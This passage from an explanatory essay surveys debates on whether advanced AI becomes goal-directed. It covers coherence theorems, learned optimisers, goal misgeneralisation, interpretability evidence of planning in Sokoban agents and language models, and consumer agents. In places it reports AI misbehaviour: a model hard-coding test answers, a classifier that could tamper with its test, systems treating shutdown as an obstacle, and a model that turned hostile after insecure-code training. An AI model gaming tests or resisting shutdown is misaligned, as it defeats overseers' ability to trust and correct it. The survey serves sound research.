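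Shah answered that many people, including some of his relatives, can best predict a laptop's behaviour by supposing that it wants something, yet they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. This counts against a test that depends on how much the observer knows, but less against Fernandez's other version, which is based on the shortest program that makes the prediction. Another commenter noted that anyone applying the test to a proposed AI would first have to work out how it would behave, and would then learn nothing more from the test.

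Perhaps twitching is possible but rare. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, described theorems about randomly drawn reward functions that give each state of the world its own score. For most of these functions, a far-sighted system does best by moving towards states from which it can still reach many others, and only unusual ones make twitching the best policy. If the scores attach to whole histories instead of states, every sequence of movements is equally likely to get the top score, and the tendency disappears. Forecasters who want to use the theorems would need to know whether real systems acquire preferences over states or over histories.

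### The assistant at the gym

Grace, who wrote most of the AI Impacts page, thought that Shah had proved less than his readers supposed. A behaviour can be compatible with consistency without being likely, and behaviour that an onlooker could interpret as consistent may still come from conflicting preferences inside the system.

In her example, an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week, or an extra $52 a year, for less than it first had for $5. An onlooker could suppose that the program likes agreeing to things. Suppose instead that it has separate preferences for a better membership and for saving money, and weighs them differently each time. Let m be the weekly value it puts on morning classes and d the value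 it puts on using the gym outside the evening. Upgrading implies that m is at least 2, and accepting the discount implies that m + d is at most 1. Since d can't be negative, no single set of values fits both choices.

Grace compares this to two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple is happy there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. Likewise, a system with conflicting preferences would have a reason to change, even though it currently behaves like a system without them.

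She describes three ways this could make a system more consistent. The system might reform itself, or its makers or the process that produces it might favour consistency, or more consistent systems might outcompete it. She works through only the first and expects the others to be similar. If the system is an assistant that spends someone else's money, its makers seem more likely to make it consistent, because they would hear the complaints and could change the program.

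Grace gives reasons to expect that greater consistency will make a system more goal-directed, though it need not. A system that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a number such as twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated wish, such as to ride a dolphin. It then pursues roughly what it pursued before, with less waste. Similarly, a company that rotates through three chief executives with different ideas spends much of its effort undoing earlier decisions, and would achieve more under any one of them. Real AI systems that have anything like preferences probably start with ordinary ones, such as money, points or clicks, so Grace thinks few would end up twitching aimlessly.

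Some odd preferences would survive the pressure to be consistent. A system that always trades up to fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays, and up to ten on other days, is perfectly consistent and faces no internal pressure to change, though its owner might still object. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the system buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have wasted $2.

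Grace does not conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong this pressure is. People still make inconsistent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, although she notes that computer engineers have achieved in decades what took evolution far longer. It isn't clear that the argument applies to a system with no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways. According to AI Impacts, a system would reform itself only if it detected the inconsistency, expected a loss big enough to matter, treated the loss as a reason to change and could alter its own preferences. Most deployed language models fail the last condition, because using a model does not change its weights. A commenter on Grace's essay suggested a simpler remedy, in which a system prevents the particular loss, for instance with a rule against evening discounts,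 and leaves its other preferences as inconsistent as before.

Grace and Shah then found that they had been arguing about different steps. Shah accepted that a system with weak, conflicting goals has some reason to become one with strong goals. He had been disputing the inference from "intelligent" to "has goals", which he thought was doubtful for a very capable expert system (a program that applies a large store of specialist rules) or for the language model GPT-3. Grace suggested that his title would mislead fewer people if it said that coherence arguments do not "entail" goal-directed behaviour, instead of "imply", and the title now uses "entail".

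### Health points

Richard Ngo, who had doubts about the intentional stance, was not satisfied with Grace's answer either. It relies on a system having real preferences inside it, separate from its behaviour. But in a footnote she suggests that a preference could be a tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is again a fact about behaviour. Ngo's objection to the claim that systems with weak goals will become utility maximisers was that nobody yet knew what it meant for a real machine, not that it was false.

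Ngo compared utility to the health points of a character in a computer game, who dies when they reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and people do die if they suffer enough damage, but it does not follow that people have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, replied that if similar arguments showed that doctors should rank patients by such a number, that would be an important discovery for medicine, even without a definition of "damage". Ngo agreed that the number might help with ranking patients, but he would not want an engineer to design an artificial liver to maximise health points, because they have no meaning at the level of cells and tissues.

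This objection is strongest against claims about what goes on inside a network. It is weaker against the gym example if we measure the loss in the owner's money, because that requires no theory of what the assistant wants. But then it is the owner who has a reason to make the assistant consistent, just as the buyer of any product wants fewer mistakes.

### The egg and the wedding album

Thornley disputed an earlier step in the argument. Writers on AI safety had often cited "coherence theorems", which were said to show that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley examined the theorems they had cited and found that none of them shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern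 bets that are certain to lose money, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem covers dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

The remaining arguments, money pumps, depend on assumptions about how an agent will choose. Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. Someone may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, but adding a dollar to the egg may not make them prefer it. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps violates completeness, so no utility function can represent its preferences.

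To pump this agent, a trader first offers it the album in exchange for the egg, and it may accept because it has no preference between them. The trader then offers the egg back in exchange for the album and a dollar. If the agent accepts again, it ends up with the egg and a dollar less. But it doesn't have to make both trades, and Thornley gives a rule that prevents the loss: the agent never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It turned down the egg when it took the album, so it won't accept the egg minus a dollar, and it keeps the album.

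The rule also never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows which trades are coming, can think ahead and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent gave up A, and the rule now forbids B because B is worse than A. The rule would make the agent act against its preferences only if the one remaining option, C, were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that had thought ahead would not have given up A for a choice between B and C.

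The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book offers a money pump for each of the four axioms, would reject the rule. He assumes that the rationality of a choice depends only on the options still ahead, so the egg the agent gave up should no longer matter. Thornley replies that, whatever its merits as a standard of rationality, this assumption is doubtful as a prediction about an advanced AI, since remembering the egg has no downside and saves a dollar. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent whose preferences have gaps.

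Many of the replies were about the title. Several readers thought that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result was obviously a coherence theorem, because it derives an important property from reasonable principles. Thornley accepted that use of the term, but the result still would not show that an agent that fails to maximise expected utility must sometimes waste what it values. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate took place, found completeness quite reasonable. He challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences that did not seem foolish. He also objected that hardly anyone believed the strong claim, since a system could break the axioms in one trivial case and be just as dangerous. Another reader suspected that the rule would fail against a clever opponent, and thought that an agent that has to plan around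 every possible trade might as well have complete preferences.

An agent can also avoid every loss and still miss gains. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker imagines a trader who refuses to give one mushroom for one pepper, and also refuses to give one pepper for two mushrooms. Nobody can exploit this trader, but it would gain a mushroom by making both swaps. Getting from "can't be exploited" to "has a utility function" therefore also requires assuming that the system will not pass up gains like this. Competition may put systems at a disadvantage for missing gains as well as for taking losses, which is a better reason to expect consistency than the threat of a malicious trader.

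How much Thornley's argument matters here depends on what would make a system safe or passive. An agent that can't rank the egg against the album may still prefer more money to less, and work hard to get it. Incomplete preferences rule out a utility function, but not goals or instrumental subgoals.

### Caring about outcomes

The dispute was still open in June 2024, when a forum member, sunwillrise, asked *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* Sunwillrise was baffled by the reception of Thornley's essay, which had drawn more than a hundred upvotes and over a hundred comments. Habryka had nevertheless replied that it seemed wrong and that he expected someone else to supply the details. That August John Wentworth, a researcher whose earlier work on incomplete preferences Thornley had discussed, published *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). It describes a system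 moving between states in a world without chance, and considers only values that depend on the state at a final time.

That restriction blocks Shah's construction, because a score for the final state can't reward twitching for its own sake. A robot might be able to finish in either the kitchen or the garage, but go to the kitchen when it starts in the hall and to the garage when it starts in the garden. No score for final states explains both choices unless it rates the two rooms equally. Consistency now constrains behaviour, but only because we have assumed that the system cares where it ends up.

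A later commenter on Shah's essay made the same division. The first half of the case for dangerous maximisers is that a very competent system will seek resources if it cares about future outcomes. The second is a reason why it would care about them, which the commenter left open to any good explanation, such as the way developers train it. The surviving part of the older argument therefore applies to systems that already have some goals, such as the assistant at the gym. Their makers, their competitors or the systems themselves may have reason to turn weak and conflicting goals into stronger ones, though nobody has measured how strong that pressure is. The argument gives no reason why a system without goals, such as the route planner, would acquire any.

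## 2019 to 2025: whether training produces goal-seeking whatever the design

Training might give a system the goals that consistency alone does not. Since 2019, several researchers have argued that a system which learns to solve hard enough problems will come to pursue outcomes, even if its developers only wanted high scores. The strongest version of the claim is that agency emerges in any kind of network and under any training method.

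### A program for any maze

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave a detailed account of how this could happen. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did all the searching. Most trained networks resemble the bottle cap. For example, a training algorithm searches for weights that make an image classifier accurate, and the classifier then just computes an answer for each picture. But training could also produce a network that does its own searching, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser. A plainer name is a learned optimiser.

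Whether training favours a system that searches for ways to reach a goal depends on the task. A few simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so search would add nothing. Chess has too many positions to store a reply for each, and the best chess programs of the time searched through possible moves at each turn, although engineers had written that search by hand.

Hubinger and colleagues put this reasoning into a toy model. Let P be the total effort that the training algorithm can spend, measured in bits, where one bit is enough to rule out half the remaining candidates. The environment contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different response. Building a network that can do x bits of searching for itself uses up f(x) bits of the effort. The rest goes into stored responses, which have to cover all N situations, whereas the network can apply its whole search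 to whichever situation it is in. Training then favours the value of x that maximises

(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 20 bits to build. With 10 situations, stored responses alone provide 100 bits for each. Each bit of search adds one bit but takes two away from the stored responses, so the best network doesn't search at all. With 100 situations, stored responses alone provide only 10 bits for each, while using all of P for search provides 50.

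The result depends heavily on the assumption that no two situations have anything in common. In practice, a response that works in one situation usually helps in others, so a given number of stored responses covers more situations than it does in the model. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that many of the model's assumptions are questionable.

Their other argument is about simplicity. A list of the turns needed to get through a long maze takes more space than a program that can solve any maze. If training favors simpler networks, it might produce the general program even when it uses only one maze.

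Neither argument covers every system. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that a table that learns the right output for each input separately will never be an optimiser. Penalising slow computation favours stored responses over search. Training also changes a network in small steps, most of which have to improve its score, so it may never produce a search procedure if half of one is useless. Large networks that can save intermediate results are more likely to develop one. In 2019 developers usually used far more computation to train a network than to run it, and Hubinger and colleagues thought this generally favoured well-tuned rules of thumb.

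A large network can do a lot with such rules. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the one. The memorised fact also helped it to predict that volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960 had come out in 1995. A rule of thumb can therefore be compact and widely useful, which weakens the argument that training must produce search to save space. But addition doesn't require looking ahead, so the example doesn't show whether rules of thumb would be enough for a task that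 does.

### A classifier that leaves its test alone

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, used the phrase "convergent rationality" in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019) for the broader idea that AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable, in the sense of choosing actions for their consequences. He separated this from the prediction that people will build agents on purpose, and he considered deliberately building agents the larger source of risk.

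Krueger's main example was a classifier scored on accuracy. Some pictures are too unclear for it to tell a cat from a dog, but if the test contained only cats, it could score 100 per cent by always answering "cat". A system that pursued accuracy as a goal would therefore have a reason to change the test. In his experience, ordinary classifiers don't do this even when they can. Strong convergent rationality predicts that they would start to, given enough capacity and training pressure.

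Krueger suspected this was wrong. He thought a system might improve its own reasoning many times without crossing certain limits, just as someone who keeps adding one never reaches infinity. Designers also have much control over how rational a system is, since they can make it consider only its current decision or give it a fixed and faulty model of the world.

The way classifiers learn supports his doubt. Developers normally fix the training pictures in advance, so the network's outputs can't change them, and a disposition to tamper could never raise its score, however much capacity it has. But a route planner scored on its predicted arrival times can change the traffic it is predicting, because drivers follow its directions.

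Limits that designers impose can still fail. A reader of Krueger's post recalled simulated robots that OpenAI had trained using a network with no memory. OpenAI's researchers believed that in some cases a robot stored information in the position of its arms, which it could then observe at the next step, giving it a kind of memory that the network's design did not provide. But reinforcement learning had trained these robots to act from the start, so this is an example of an agent becoming more capable rather than a predictor becoming an agent.

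Shah already expected people to build goal-directed systems. Setting that expectation aside, he couldn't see what was left of Krueger's idea apart from learned optimisers. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski replied to Krueger that even a 1 per cent chance of convergent rationality would justify most of the same precautions. He may be right, but his argument is about what to do under uncertainty and isn't evidence that the tendency exists.

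### Aims that end with the episode

Shah had also observed that reinforcement learning usually takes place in episodes that end. Suppose a warehouse robot trains in ten-minute runs and is scored at the end of each. If it spends the last minute of a run preparing for the following week, it will lose points, so training discourages long-term aims that reduce the score within a run. Training does not discourage a long-term aim that happens to produce the same behaviour within each run as an aim covering only those ten minutes, because both lead to the same score.

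Krueger and Shah discussed what a short-term aim could mean. One system might care about the next five seconds and, once they have passed, about nothing. Another might always care about the next five seconds, so that after two seconds it also cares about the sixth and seventh. Shah considered the second system less rational because its preferences keep changing. Another reader, Donald Hobson, argued that if a system that cares only about the next hour built a successor, it would build one that cared only about the first hour after its creation. On that view, self-improvement need not turn a short horizon into a long one, though Hobson did not think this would make the system safe.

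### Long tasks and obstacles

In 2023, AI systems were poor at long projects, such as large feats of engineering, and showed few signs of wanting anything. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), argued that year that these were more or less the same fact. He reasoned that any long project in a complicated world meets one unexpected obstacle after another, so a system that reliably finishes has to keep returning to the same target instead of taking up a new one each time.

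Soares meant only this by wanting, and he made no claim about what goes on inside the system. Nobody thinks that a blender wants to blend apples, but people would reasonably talk about its goals if it threw out the oranges in its jug, went to the pantry for apples and then found a socket.

Soares then argued that the system may pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they ended up wanting good meals and the admiration of their friends, and later invented birth control. He warned that a system good at overcoming obstacles in pursuit of the wrong goal would treat people who try to switch it off as another obstacle.

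Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in 2025 in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of their book about the dangers of AI. They wrote that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that longer tasks require more initiative. One of their examples was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It sometimes made a program pass its tests by having it return the expected answers instead of solving the problem, although neither Anthropic nor its users wanted this.

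Soares called the link between long tasks and wanting almost tautological, but it is hard to say how much follows from it. A self-driving car that crosses a continent has to get around closed roads, so by his definition it wants to reach the address its passenger entered. Once it arrives, it may want nothing until somebody enters another. If the passenger cancels the trip halfway, the cancellation is an obstacle only if the car steers towards the original address regardless, rather than towards whatever address is currently entered. Both kinds of car get around closed roads equally well, so we can't infer from success at long tasks which kind training will produce.

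The persistence may come from outside the trained network. A scaffold can keep calling a language model until a program passes its tests, while the model only suggests the next edit. Soares's argument therefore gives good reason to expect goal-directed behaviour from whatever system completes the task, but it doesn't show that the network has an aim that outlasts the task.

### Running past the coin

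Experimental evidence supports the claim that a system can learn a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues had imagined an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors, it might still look for a door, or it might go to anything red. In 2022 Lauro Langosco, Krueger and others demonstrated something similar in CoinRun, a video game where the player runs and jumps towards a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, still jumping over obstacles competently. The reward had been correct, since the agent scored only by getting the coin.

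The agent's skill carried over to the new levels, but its apparent aim was to reach the right-hand end. This fits Soares's second step but doesn't show that the agent was a learned optimiser, because a habit of running right and jumping over obstacles would produce the same behaviour without any search.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner disputed the common assumption that a system trained by reinforcement learning will come to want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza, for example, would have to choose the reward signal over the pizza. Turner argued that training gives us little reason to expect this, because reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to decide which of the network's computations to strengthen. In CoinRun, training strengthened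 whatever had led the agent to the right, and the network did not have to represent the reward.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the argument to training that adjusts behaviour directly in response to reward, without a model for planning. The argument does not cover programs such as AlphaZero, which choose each move by searching for positions they rate as likely to lead to a win. Turner has also argued that in most cases of cheating by language models, such as hard-coding the answers to tests, the model has found an unintended solution, and that this is not evidence that it pursues reward for its own sake.

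Soares could accept all of this. If Turner is right, it is harder to predict what a trained system will seek, but the system might still seek something. Reward could strengthen a plan for reaching the end of the level, as well as a habit of running right. Researchers often can't tell the two apart from behaviour alone, so they have looked inside networks for plans.

### Pushing boxes

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner may make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that solves 97.3 per cent of levels it has not seen before. Its training was "model-free", meaning that the developers rewarded good play but gave it no separate model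 for predicting the results of moves. The network is recurrent, so it carries its internal activity from one step to the next, and it goes through three rounds of computation before each move.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. They guessed that the network would represent, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if any. To check, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activity. The probes predicted the pushes far better than similar ones given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, they tended to form routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before starting, the routes became more accurate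 and the agent solved more of the difficult levels.

A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so the researchers also tried to change the plan. They made 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and normally took the short one. They then altered its internal activity, adding the pattern for "never step here" along the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer of the network they altered. With random patterns of similar strength, it did so in 28 to 34 per cent. In another 200 levels they tried to make it push a box the long way round, and succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, against 4 to 32 per cent with random patterns.

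In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how a network of the same design produces its routes. The network's memory contains grids of numbers that match the layout of the board. In one grid, for example, a high number on a square means a box on that square will move right. The learned weights extend each route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Where a route runs into a wall, the weights produce negative numbers, which spread back along the route and erase it so another can replace it. If two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

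Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by erasing what the network had stored in these grids on the previous step. Erasing all 59 grids that held routes cut the rate at which it solved levels by 57.6 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of those grids cut it by 41.3 per cent, while erasing the 37 grids that didn't hold routes cut it by only 10.5 per cent. The researchers also made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. The network could then solve a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They found the same main components in four more networks they had trained from different random starting points.

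Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic learned optimisers exist. The network generates routes, discards bad ones and chooses between the rest, which is much closer to search than to a list of habits. It is less clear that the network represents an objective, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. Training penalised the network slightly for every move, but the numbers in the grids don't record how long a route is. The network tends to take shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner.

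Its search is also narrow, covering only steps and pushes, and nothing in these experiments suggests an aim that continues after the boxes are in place. The argument from varied tasks was right that training can produce planning that nobody programmed, but the aim in this case appears to be as limited as Shah's point about episodes would suggest.

### Choosing the rhyme first

Language models first learn by predicting text, which gives them no obvious reason to plan. But Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that a system that has to predict people might learn to plan, because people plan. Rhyming verse is a convenient test of planning, because a poet often has to choose the last word of a line before writing the rest.

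Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." To see when it had chosen the rhyme, they built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million simpler units, called features, many of which respond to a single recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

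When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" in the original model, the model tended to write a line that led up to "habit", with different words in the middle. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line break.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or their method misses some of its plans. They estimate that the method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try.

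Later studies of openly available models disagree about how common this is. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. They took the average difference in a model's activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added it at a single position in a new poem. After a line ending in "wing", one model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with the added activity it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". These interventions worked across the models, including base models with no post-training, and Maar and colleagues called planning a universal mechanism.

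Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, reached a narrower conclusion. They replaced a model's activity at the line break with its activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, 63 per cent of the lines switched to the other rhyme when the replacement was made at the most effective layer. In all the other models they tested, which had up to 70 billion weights, almost none did. A probe could still detect the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest of these models, but the models did not use that information and instead relied on the rhyming word in the first line throughout the second.

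Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. Maar and colleagues intervened wherever it worked best, which in most models was the rhyming word itself. Altering that word would change the rhyme even in a model that did not start working out the rhyme until the end of the line. But in another test they removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model supply the missing word. It restored the rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the second line must have been leading up to the rhyme. Many models therefore seem to write towards a rhyme without storing a separate plan at the line break.

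*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found that planning depends on the size of the model and on the task. Qwen-3 models were given sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must already represent "accountant" to predict "an" rather than "a". Of the five sizes examined in detail, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, only the largest did this reliably. Switching off its features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and boosting the corresponding features in models that had failed made it more likely. In rhyming couplets, though, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead.

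These plans cover a few words and help the network continue a pattern in the text. They are good evidence that a network can learn to look ahead from prediction alone, but we can infer little from them about whether it would try to bring anything about in the world.

### What would count as a counterexample

Hubinger and colleagues' table of stored answers never searches, however large it grows, so "regardless of implementation" is not literally true. It is more plausible that any network that becomes good enough at tasks requiring foresight will plan internally, but researchers have tested this on only a few designs so far.

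Bush and colleagues repeated parts of their study on other networks. A one-layer version, which solved 84.9 per cent of new levels, appeared to plan. So did a nine-layer version with only one round of computation per move, which solved 94.2 per cent. Preliminary tests on a network with no memory suggested that it worked out its routes over successive layers. In a simplified form of Pac-Man, they found little sign of the representation of the agent's movements that they had found in Sokoban, though they could decode a related one after some experimentation. They say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

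The main Sokoban networks are also an unusually favourable case, because the layout of their memory matches the board. Researchers chose to study them because they already behaved as if they planned, so the positive results don't show how common planning is. Bush and colleagues varied the network but kept the same method of reinforcement learning. The language models learned differently, but nearly all the tests on them involved rhymes or short answers.

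A convincing counterexample would be a network that handles unfamiliar problems as well as a planner does, even though interventions on it reveal no representation of future actions that affects its behaviour. Many of the models that Ma and Rui studied come close, because they can rhyme without using a plan at the line break. But the results of Maar and colleagues suggest that these models may still look ahead elsewhere in the line.

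Sokoban would allow a stricter test. Researchers could train several very different networks until they all solved the same share of new levels, then add boxes or move walls during play. Bush and colleagues give examples of their agent revising its routes in levels like these. If another network adapted equally well, and its play didn't change when researchers erased everything their probes had identified as a possible plan, that would be strong evidence that foresight doesn't require internal search. It would not be conclusive, because the probes might have missed a plan stored in an unexpected form.

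## 2020 to 2026: text predictors, the agents built from them, and designs meant to stay non-agentic

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, trained only to predict text. Given the opening of a story about a smuggler, a model of this kind could work out whom to bribe and how to get a visa, but it would have written the smuggler's arrest just as readily.

People who expected capable AI to pursue goals had not predicted a system like GPT-3, which could discuss almost any subject and then do nothing until someone typed again. It also differed from the tool Karnofsky had imagined, which would calculate the results of actions and report them, because GPT-3 could also speak as a character with aims. The philosopher David Chalmers compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents.

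### One model, many characters

*janus simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts how writers in the 2010s argued over which kind of AI would be safest, such as an agent or an "oracle" that answers a question and waits for the next. In September 2022 a researcher who writes as janus argued that language models were none of these kinds and proposed calling them simulators. On this view the network resembles the laws of physics, which govern both a person pursuing a career and a rock rolling downhill but don't pursue anything. Likewise, one network can continue the words of a character who wants to save a city and of one who wants to burn it down. Better prediction also need not produce characters who plan better, because the people in real texts often plan badly.

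Janus also argued that a network can't improve its score during pretraining by steering what comes next, because it never receives its own output as input. If a villain's defeat is the likely continuation, the network scores best by predicting it.

Andreas (2022) tested a small version of this idea in *Language Models as Agent Models*. The experiment used an imaginary encyclopedia with three kinds of author. One kind believes one set of statements, another believes a different set, and the third believes both sets, including the contradictions between them. Each article has a single author and lists ten statements which that author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels.

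The articles the network then wrote were mostly internally consistent. Of these articles, 31 per cent fitted the first kind of author, 33 per cent the second, and 36 per cent only the kind that believes everything. A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's internal activity early in an article. When Andreas started the network with the average activity from articles by the first kind of author, it wrote as that kind 89 per cent of the time. Andreas concluded that the network as a whole was clearly not an agent, since its beliefs changed from one article to the next, but that it could be made to act like one of the authors.

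Andreas describes a similar, small-scale result from real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single neuron came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted whether the rating was good or bad with 92 per cent accuracy. Fixing that neuron at its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews. The experiment shows that a network can pick up a writer's purpose from text alone and use it to generate text, although liking a product is much simpler than having a plan.

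Yudkowsky pointed out that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. Someone can choose the primes 89 and 97, multiply them, and write "8,633 = 89 × 97". A model that processes the text from left to right receives the product first, so it has to factorise 8,633 to predict the rest. A model is therefore not necessarily limited to the abilities of the people it imitates, though the word "simulator" may suggest that it is.

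### Learning to act by predicting people who act

In 2023 a commenter on LessWrong wrote that the argument about tools becoming agents had seemed almost convincing until language models showed "a very surprising lack of agency". Gwern replied that they had an enormous amount, because nearly all text comes from people trying to get something done, and a network that learns to predict what they do next has learned how to act. Engineers call this kind of learning by imitation behavioural cloning. Gwern added that language models write plans without being asked and can usefully control robots with no further training.

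Some experiments with simulated robots fit this account. Researchers trained a network on recordings of the robots to predict each movement from what had happened so far and the score the robot went on to achieve. They could then specify a high score and use the predicted movements to control a robot. In one reported experiment, a network trained on random movements reached only 4 per cent of the performance of one trained on expert movements. Both networks learned by prediction, so most of the skill must have come from the experts in the recordings.

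The commenter replied that language models will use tools that people give them, but show no drive to change the world to their liking. The two were partly discussing different things, since Gwern's evidence concerns capability and the commenter was describing propensity. A network can learn from text how to pursue many goals while the prompt determines which one it pursues, if any.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a model trained only to match human text is not goal-directed, but that a scaffold can make it behave as if it were by putting a goal in each prompt. They also warn that imitation can bring in goals nobody mentioned. If the text suggests a speaker who would resist being switched off, the model may write what such a speaker would write. This could matter a great deal once a scaffold carries out what the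 model writes.

Post-training gives the model one character to play most of the time. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call this character the Assistant and suggest that post-training mainly refines it. Their evidence includes experiments in which a model trained to write code with security flaws began to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same, but someone who adds flaws unasked is probably malicious, while someone who adds them on request may just be following instructions.

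In another test, the experimenters began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about keeping a secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was to make paperclips. This is a stock example from writing about AI takeover, and training is unlikely to have rewarded it. Marks and colleagues think the model was choosing a plausible secret for an AI character. They leave open whether all of a model's aims belong to the character or the network has some of its own. Even if they all belong to the character, an Assistant that keeps the same aims across millions of conversations is more like an agent than a base model that imitates a different author in each document.

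### From the command line to consumer agents

People began building agents from these predictors almost immediately. In June 2020, within weeks of getting access to OpenAI's model, someone connected it to a computer's command line and tried to make it work autonomously. By 2023, OpenAI offered plugins and other software that let its models browse the web and run code.

That spring, a program called AutoGPT attracted wide attention. The user typed a goal in ordinary language, and the program repeatedly had a language model list tasks, order them and carry them out. A demonstration version could invent a recipe for a particular holiday, but AutoGPT failed at most goals. One commenter observed that its agent-like behaviour came from a planning loop that programmers had specified, rather than emerging as the model became more intelligent.

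In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of a feature that let Claude look at screenshots, move the cursor and click buttons. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* describes a video in which Claude fills in and submits a form for a fictional supplier. The agents on sale at the time mostly did monotonous work such as filing expense reports, partly because they were unreliable and developers were wary of using them where mistakes would be serious.

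Developers then used more reinforcement learning on long tasks, which moved some of the agency from the scaffold into the model's weights. By 2026, combining a model with a scaffold was standard enough to be the subject of a graduate textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

Companies then released agents for the general public. OpenAI launched its Dots in September 2026 and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Fortune reported. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with the company's agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA.

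### How well the economic forecast has done

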